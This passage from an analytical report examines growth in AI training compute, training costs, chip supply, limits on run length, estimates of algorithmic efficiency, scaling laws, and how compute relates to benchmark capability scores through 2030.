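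The second method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price a cloud company charges customers who commit for three years. The resulting cost grows 2.5 times a year, almost the same rate as under the first method, but is about twice as high on average. A rental price covers the building, its staff, maintenance and the cloud company's profit, and the first method includes none of these. Large developers also tend to own their chips or negotiate a discount, so public prices overstate what they pay.

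Only two models allow a comparison with real costs, and in both cases the first method came out too low.

| Model | Value lost plus electricity | Cloud price | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | About $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |

Cottier and colleagues consider each estimate accurate to within a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's own chips, which have never had a sale price. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the growth rate is still correct. But leaving out the models trained on Google's chips raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.0.

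Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year, rather than 2.4 times, and gives no uncertainty interval. Grok 4 is a partial test of the two rates. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. That is about $2 an hour, which looks like a rental price, so the figure comparable with GPT-4's $40 million is about half, or $245 million. Starting from GPT-4's cost, growth of 2.4 times a year gives $310 million by July 2025, and growth of 3.5 times gives $740 million. The slower rate comes closer to $245 million, but the estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours is doubtful.

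Growth in compute should roughly equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in chip performance per dollar. On the dashboard, performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying that by spending growth of 3.5 times a year gives 5.2 times a year for compute, close to the measured 5. The older figures also fit. The 13-fold gain from the K80 to the A100 is 1.6 times a year, and multiplying that by spending growth of 2.4 times a year gives 3.8, compared with 4.2 for training compute since 2018. The first match may be partly luck, because performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

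Cheaper computation explains only a small part of the ten-year ratio. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.49 times a year, it rises 54-fold over a decade, while spending that grows 2.4 times a year rises 6,300-fold.

### Outgrowing the supply of chips

Spending on one run can grow this fast for a while because the run starts as a tiny part of the industry. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, a 2026 article on Epoch AI's data, puts the growth of the world's AI chip capacity since 2022 at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of that capacity grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

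The rate of 3.3 is probably out of date. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, it comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, which include the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI now says the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. At that later rate, the largest run's share doubles every year.

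Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that chip makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. At 35% utilization, training Grok 4 would have occupied 46,000 H100s for a year, or 0.4% of that total.

No developer has the world's chips to itself, so the practical ceiling is much lower than 100%. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

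| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million of the 16 million that were probably in operation, or 38%. About half of OpenAI's share went to serving users in 2025, a larger fraction than in 2024.

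Frontier developers can therefore keep increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world total grew only 2.6 times in the latest year, and at that rate they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

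After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold growth each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How long a run can last

Developers can use more compute without adding chips by training for longer, though this has drawbacks. Epoch AI finds that the training runs of frontier language models have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. More or better hardware therefore accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6 in the fivefold annual growth in compute.

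The argument comes from Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. It can buy chips now and train for a long time, or wait for better ones and train for less. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years that ends on the deadline gets an amount proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

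This is largest when L = 1/g. With g = 0.281, a rate for hardware alone, the best length is 3.55 years. Algorithms improve too, so a developer that waits also gets more out of each operation. Epoch AI's newer analysis has hardware improving 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times:

L = 1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate for algorithms could be anywhere from 2 to 6. On the current trend, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

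This limit is soft, because by the same formula a year-long run gets only 6% less than the best possible result, though a two-year run gets less than half of it. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs stayed within all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data didn't support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. An Epoch AI researcher replied in the comments that the argument still gives a compelling upper bound.

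The trend towards longer training runs is also less clear among the best-documented models. GPT-4 took about 95 days to train in 2022. Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 78 days in 2024 if all 16,384 chips had run throughout, and Grok 3 probably took about 100 days. Three models are too few to refute a trend fitted to 38, but they give little reason to expect nine-month runs by 2027.

If training runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares the actual trend, which grew 4.8 times a year, with the compute the same hardware could have supplied in a run of exactly one year, which grew 3.2 times a year (2.3–4.3). If the limit is one year instead of nine months, the two trends meet in March 2029.

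### Growth to 2030

The table projects training compute five years forward from Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP under different assumptions. The last column gives the projected run's share of the computation all the world's AI chips could do in a year, assuming that total capacity starts at 12 million H100-equivalents and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that utilization is 35%.

| Growth in training compute | FLOP in July 2030 | Share of a year's world capacity |
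|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year throughout | 1.6e30 | 12% |
| 5 times until mid-2027, then 3.6 (runs stop lengthening) | 5.7e29 | 4% |
| 5 times until mid-2027, then 2.5 (the pace of chip supply) | 2.0e29 | 1.5% |
| 2.5 times a year throughout | 4.9e28 | 0.4% |

Compute growth of five times a year looks possible until 2030 but demanding. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips for research, training and serving all its users. The single training run in the table's top row would use about the same share. If costs kept rising 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, that run would cost about $260 billion. If they rose 2.4 times a year, it would cost $39 billion, but compute could then grow fivefold a year only if performance per dollar more than doubled every year.

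The case for continued growth rests partly on a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI. The study extrapolated the compute, power and data needed to stay on trend until 2030, and found that each bottleneck could probably be overcome, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Recent spending and chip shipments support this. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

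Growth in training compute may slow because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors will also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on the current trend might not arrive until around 2035. Training compute could still grow fivefold annually for another year or two if developers gave final runs a larger share of their chips. They have room to do so because final runs accounted for a minority of spending on R&D compute at the three companies Epoch AI examined.

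Construction has so far gone faster than this argument assumed. The argument dated Meta's Hyperion site to late 2029 or 2030, but the forecast in the November 2026 dashboard is 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Power has not held back the largest sites either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year, partly because chips do more work per watt. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that a training run would draw one gigawatt in 2028. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic already had about 1.1 gigawatts by September 2026, though Anthropic might not use all of it for one run.

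Plans for the next sites point to slower growth. Colossus 2 is due to have 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 and Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028, a rise of 2.2 times a year. Larger sites could still appear, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those opening by early 2028 should already be under construction. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have to train the largest models for longer or spread the training over more sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

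## Adjusting for more efficient algorithms

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it took the same amount of compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The ratio of their training compute is one, which reflects none of this improvement.

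Between the two releases, developers had found better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers express such gains as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same result. Suppose an old method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 2e23. The efficiency gain is then a factor of five. If a developer uses the new method for a run of 1e25 FLOP, the old method would have needed 5e25 to do as well, and this larger amount is the run's effective compute:

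effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

In this example, physical compute rose tenfold and effective compute rose 50-fold. Estimators have to infer the increase in effective compute from other models, because it refers to a training run that nobody carried out.

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI rebuilt 15 open-source image-recognition networks and reported in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the accuracy chosen. An early network needs only a little more compute to reach a low target, so newer methods seem to save little. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high one, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer methods.

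### Estimates for language models

The usual figure of about three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. The results measure loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. In simplified form, they fitted this formula:

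loss = A ÷ (N × pᵗ)^α + B ÷ (D × qᵗ)^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. p and q are the factors by which models' use of parameters and data improves each year, and the fit determines them along with the constants A, B, α and β. Since compute is roughly 6ND, efficiency improves by a factor of p × q a year.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4). Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gave a similar rate, a factor of 2.9 a year, but a much wider interval of 1.6 to 256.

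The formula assumes that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has objected that some had better methods than others, and that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a wider range of tests. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models. To separate better methods from larger training runs, they also needed to know how much capability rises when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. Meta had released each of three Llama generations in several sizes, trained in much the same way, so they fitted a line to each family:

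capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Within a model family, only compute changes, and the slope k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The range was wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because estimates of k varied between the model families. The first two Llama generations implied yearly gains of 5 times and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implied 20 times. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

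The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after the first model reaches it. For models released from 2023 to 2025, it combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen score levels, it fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

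The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average with subjective weights was 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The lines fell by factors ranging from 2 to 30,000 a year, and the steepest was fitted to six models released within seven months. Without that line, the weighted average drops to 25.

A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. The reader also blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had arguably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Rerunning the analysis without them gave 44 and 16, so they don't explain most of the result. MIRI expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

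| What the estimate follows | Models released | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Not given |
| Loss in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.4 |
| Most capable models | To 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Models with the best methods | To 2025 | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Catching up, median line | 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2–30,000 across score levels |
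| Catching up, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57 times | 2–30,000 across score levels |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates based on loss cover only pre-training. Benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning. But developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it as much at other work, so estimates based on scores may be too high.

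Catching up is also easier than leading, because a later developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT language model and took about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't help the leading developer reach a new one, so catch-up rates shouldn't be used to adjust a ratio between record-holders.

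Other figures near three provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 based on prices for open models, but a fall in price is not the same as a fall in training compute.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is one author's judgement, and the author warns that it might change from day to day.

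### Ten years of effective compute

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 each year, it grows by a factor of 2.7 million in ten years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, that multiplies the total by 59,000, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 160 billion. If they become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 160 trillion.

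The second result is about a thousand times the first because doubling a yearly rate multiplies the ten-year figure by 2¹⁰. Using the central estimate of a doubling every 8.4 months, instead of rounding it to three times a year, cuts the first result to 5.4e10. The full range of 1 to 50 times a year gives results from 2.7 million to 2.7e23.

Observations can't settle which estimate of the growth in effective compute is right. SNM-skip, the largest known system of July 2015, used 3.0e20 FLOP. If effective compute has grown 1.6e11 times since then, matching a current model with SNM-skip's methods would take 5e31 FLOP. If it has grown 1.6e14 times, matching one would take 5e34. Grok 4 used 5.0e26, so neither experiment is close to feasible. Also, no one has measured algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year over a whole decade.

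The yearly rates are also hard to reconcile with the designs of the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be nearly a million times as efficient. Epoch AI notes that their designs don't look different enough to account for such a gap. One explanation it suggests is better data, since developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. Estimates based on loss can't separate better data from better use of data, so they count both as algorithmic progress.

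The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small language models. They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. The largest compute saving from any single component was a factor of 1.87, which came from moving the step that keeps the network's values in a stable range.

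When they replaced four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying the separate effects predicts 3.55. They suggest that a modern network works especially badly with one old part, as a modern car might with a Model T engine. Combining the separately measured effects of innovations therefore exaggerates their total value.

They then trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network used in GNMT, at many sizes. For each type, they fitted:

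loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is roughly the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for Transformers with older components and 0.067 for LSTMs. A higher exponent means extra compute helps more. When a modern Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times as much, for the same improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, this advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29.

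The second change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found with their Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP. At Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP, the factor is more than 200, although a sensible developer would not have followed the old rule at that scale.

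| Change | Saving at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow the old rule | 352 times |
| From the old rule to the new one | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 1e16 FLOP, all the changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

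Gundlach and colleagues compare their total of 3,360 with a figure of 22,000 from the 2024 study of loss, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed halved every eight months for 11 years, the total would be about 93,000, so the gap over equal periods is closer to a factor of 28.

The total is also uncertain because calculating it requires extending the fitted curves by four or more orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI criticises as a heroic extrapolation. If the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured advantage at 1e16 FLOP unchanged, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. In all of these tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

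Other evidence on individual methods is limited. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also separated innovations that depend on compute from those that don't, but its experiments left out a full mixture-of-experts model because the researchers had too little compute to test one.

If savings grow with scale, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute and on the older method used for comparison. As developers train larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, these models improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they don't improve relative to ordinary Transformers because that saving stays at a factor of two.

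Multiplying growth in compute by a separate growth rate for algorithms is therefore misleading. Part of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms came only because compute was growing 4.4-fold a year, and the gain would shrink if developers stopped scaling up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress.

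### Measuring from one year to the next

Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion may be small when the models being compared are close in scale. He asks how fast AI could improve if AI systems did the research and the supply of chips hardly grew. In that case, savings that appear only in much larger training runs wouldn't count.

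Davidson illustrates his reply with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another on 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual measurement gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company could also train a model with the 2026 methods on only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times, and the usual measurement is slightly too high.

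He guesses that companies measure their progress this way, and he calls on them to publish the data. If he is right, scale does not greatly inflate their yearly figures.

His reply doesn't help with a ten-year comparison, because the change in scale is much larger. With the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, tripling the compute increases the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM by a factor of 1.5. Ten years of growth at 4.4 times a year increases compute 2.7 million times, which raises the advantage by a factor of about 300.

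### How much progress came from scale

The 2024 study is also the source of the claim that about two-thirds of the progress in language models over a decade came from scale. Ho and colleagues multiplied the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by a millionfold rise in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, and attributed "slightly under two-thirds" of that rise to physical compute.

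The share is calculated on a logarithmic scale, where a millionfold rise is 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%, which is closer to three-fifths. The millionfold figure comes from assuming that compute doubled every six months for ten years, although the period was 2014 to 2023. Nine years of doubling at that rate gives a 260,000-fold rise and a share of 56%.

These percentages are shares of effective compute, not of the improvement in what the models can do. Ho and colleagues therefore also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predicting text among the factors that contributed to it. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Scale accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, depending on which models they compared. Its share was 81% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and 93% between an early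 Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest a more even split between compute and better methods for recent models. The leading models gained 0.55 points a year, and better methods supplied about 0.3 points of that, or 54%. To supply the rest, compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which fits the measured trend. However, Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year for better methods, so the share from better methods could be from 18% to 91%.

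Any such split is partly arbitrary because some gains need both the new method and the extra compute. The size of this effect can be estimated from Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 1e16 and 1.3e22 FLOP, physical compute rises by 6.1 orders of magnitude. Better methods add another 3.5 orders of magnitude at the upper end, but only 1.3 of those would have been available at the lower end. The other 2.2 depend on the increase in compute.

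Scale accounts for 63% of the rise in effective compute if those 2.2 orders of magnitude count as algorithmic progress, and 86% if they count as a result of scale. The two-thirds estimate is close to 63%, so it is better read as a lower estimate of how much progress depended on scaling up.

### Suleyman's thousandfold forecast

In his April 2026 essay, Suleyman forecasts a thousandfold rise in "effective compute" by the end of 2028, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. Elsewhere in the essay, he uses the term for the number of calculations a computer performs during training, which is physical compute with no adjustment for better algorithms.

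A thousandfold increase from April 2026 to the end of 2028 requires growth of about 12.6 times a year. Physical compute has grown only four to five times a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year, faster than OpenAI's. Even if that growth continues and performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49 times a year, Anthropic's spending would buy only about 130 times as much compute by the end of 2028.

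Counting from Grok 4 in July 2025 makes the forecast easier to meet. A thousand times Grok 4's training compute is 5e29 FLOP. If training compute grew five times a year, it would still not reach that level until late 2029, about ten months after Suleyman's date.

With algorithms included, the forecast is close to the trend. Suleyman cites research finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Over the 33 months to his deadline, this multiplies effective compute by 17, and growth in physical compute of 4.4 times a year multiplies it by another 57, for a total of nearly 1,000. He may have calculated his forecast this way, although his description of effective compute suggests otherwise.

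| Growth in physical compute per year | Efficiency gain per year | Increase from April 2026 to the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | None | 57 times |
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 430 times |
| 4.4 times | 3 times | 1,100 times |
| 4.4 times | 6 times | 7,600 times |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 240 times |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 1,600 times |

The efficiency gain of 2.1 is Gundlach and colleagues' average for 2012 to 2023. The last two rows assume that the largest training runs grow only as fast as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. In that case, efficiency would have to improve about fivefold a year for the forecast to hold, and gains that depend on scale would be harder to get.

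## What compute growth says about the pace of capability gains

Capability has no unit of measurement, so a thousandfold rise in effective compute would not make a model a thousand times as capable. The usual argument from compute to capability is that training compute has grown by a known factor and performance depends on compute in a known way, so capability has grown at a certain pace and will keep growing at that pace for as long as compute keeps growing.

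The first step is reasonably secure for the largest training runs. Training Grok 4 took about 1.7 million times as much compute as the largest training run of ten years earlier, though the ratio could be off by a factor of 13. The second step holds for one narrow measure of performance, and the third is much weaker.

### Scaling laws

The narrow measure is a model's loss in predicting text. A loss of L means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L) over the text.

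Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes in 2020 and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. With the best division of compute between model size and data, the curve was:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. A million times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.3), or 0.50. So about ten years of growth in the compute used for the largest training runs only halves the loss.

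Kaplan and colleagues' curve would eventually reach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues of DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind the Chinchilla model:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. If a developer balances N and D well, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, so using a million times more compute cuts that part to about an eighth.

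By this formula, a model trained with the 3.0e20 FLOP of SNM-skip, the 2015 record-holder, would have a loss of 2.46. One trained with Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP would have a loss of 1.78, which is 28% lower. These are not the two systems' real losses, because the formula describes DeepMind's network design and data, and Grok 4's compute is far beyond the runs that DeepMind fitted it to.

The same improvement can look small or large, depending on the scale. A 28% fall in loss doubles the average probability of the correct token, from 8.5% to 17%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the doublings multiply, and the larger model gives the correct passage a probability about 5e29 times as high.

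### From loss to abilities

Success on a task can change much more abruptly than loss. Suppose a job has several steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Suppose also that a model gets 10% of steps wrong, and that each millionfold rise in compute cuts this error rate to an eighth, as it does the part of the loss above the floor. The table shows how often the model would finish the job.

| Steps in the job | Starting compute | A million times as much | A trillion times as much |
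|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 55% | 93% |
| 200 | Almost never | 9% | 75% |

Someone who tested the model only on 50-step jobs would see its success rate rise suddenly from near zero, even though its error rate per step had fallen smoothly. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that errors on real tasks fall in proportion to loss.

Loss also can't show which abilities will appear, because it is an average over all the text. A model could learn long division with little effect on its loss, since few tokens on the web depend on that skill. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models took similar amounts of compute to train, and their losses according to the formula are 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of 3%. But Gopher answered 60% of the exam questions in MMLU correctly, and Chinchilla answered 67.5%.

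Later training makes loss a weaker guide to ability. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving maths problems without making it better at predicting web pages. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to forecast its next model's loss fairly well and still not know which tasks the model will be able to do.

### Capability scores and training compute

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, giving more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

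Using a single number for capability is reasonable because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

If training compute determined capability, models with similar compute would have similar scores. The table lists models' scores on Epoch AI's index alongside estimates of their training compute. It excludes compute estimates derived from benchmark scores, which would make the comparison circular.

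| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.2 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8e24 | 111.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0e24 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 3e23 | 136.8 |

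Training compute alone is a poor guide to a model's score when comparing models from different developers and years. Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-R1 used almost the same amount of training compute, but R1, released 16 months later, scores 28 points higher. The small gpt-oss-20b scores ten points higher than GPT-4 with about a seventieth of its training compute.

Compute is a much better guide to capability within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion version and scores 15 points higher. Between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1, scores rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain per tenfold increase was 11 points from the small model to the medium one, but only 4.5 from the medium to the large. That could be a sign of diminishing returns,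 but each model's score is uncertain by several points.

At a larger scale, GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 11 points more, a rate of gain between those of Llama 3.1 and Llama 2. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. Scale probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because OpenAI had almost two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Still, the result contradicts the idea that extra pre-training had stopped improving models.

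If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 to 15 points, fivefold growth in compute each year would add about 5.5 to 10.5 points a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every frontier model gains from compute at the same rate as two Llama families.

### What sped up in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day of o1-mini's release, the line fitted to reasoning models was already almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to more than nine months of progress at the older rate.

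Training compute doesn't seem to have sped up at the same time. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for the period since 2020, fivefold a year, though the evidence for it ends in 2025. More importantly, that rate describes the largest training runs, which did not produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. That is less than 1.6-fold growth a year, enough to add only 1.5 to 3 points a year at the Llama rates.

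None of the three largest known training runs produced the top model on the index. GPT-4.5 scores five points below o1, which came out earlier. Grok 3 also scores below o1. Grok 4 comes closest, less than a point behind o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three other changes in late 2024: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to produce reasoning tokens, and developers used more compute for each answer. Because all three happened within a few months, trend data can't separate their effects. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. They could sustain that pace only because they started from a very small amount.

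The evidence that capability gains have accelerated is fairly strong. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, using only the earlier data, and checked how well each curve predicted scores over the following six months. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Some other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate of improvement after 2024 is uncertain.

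The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

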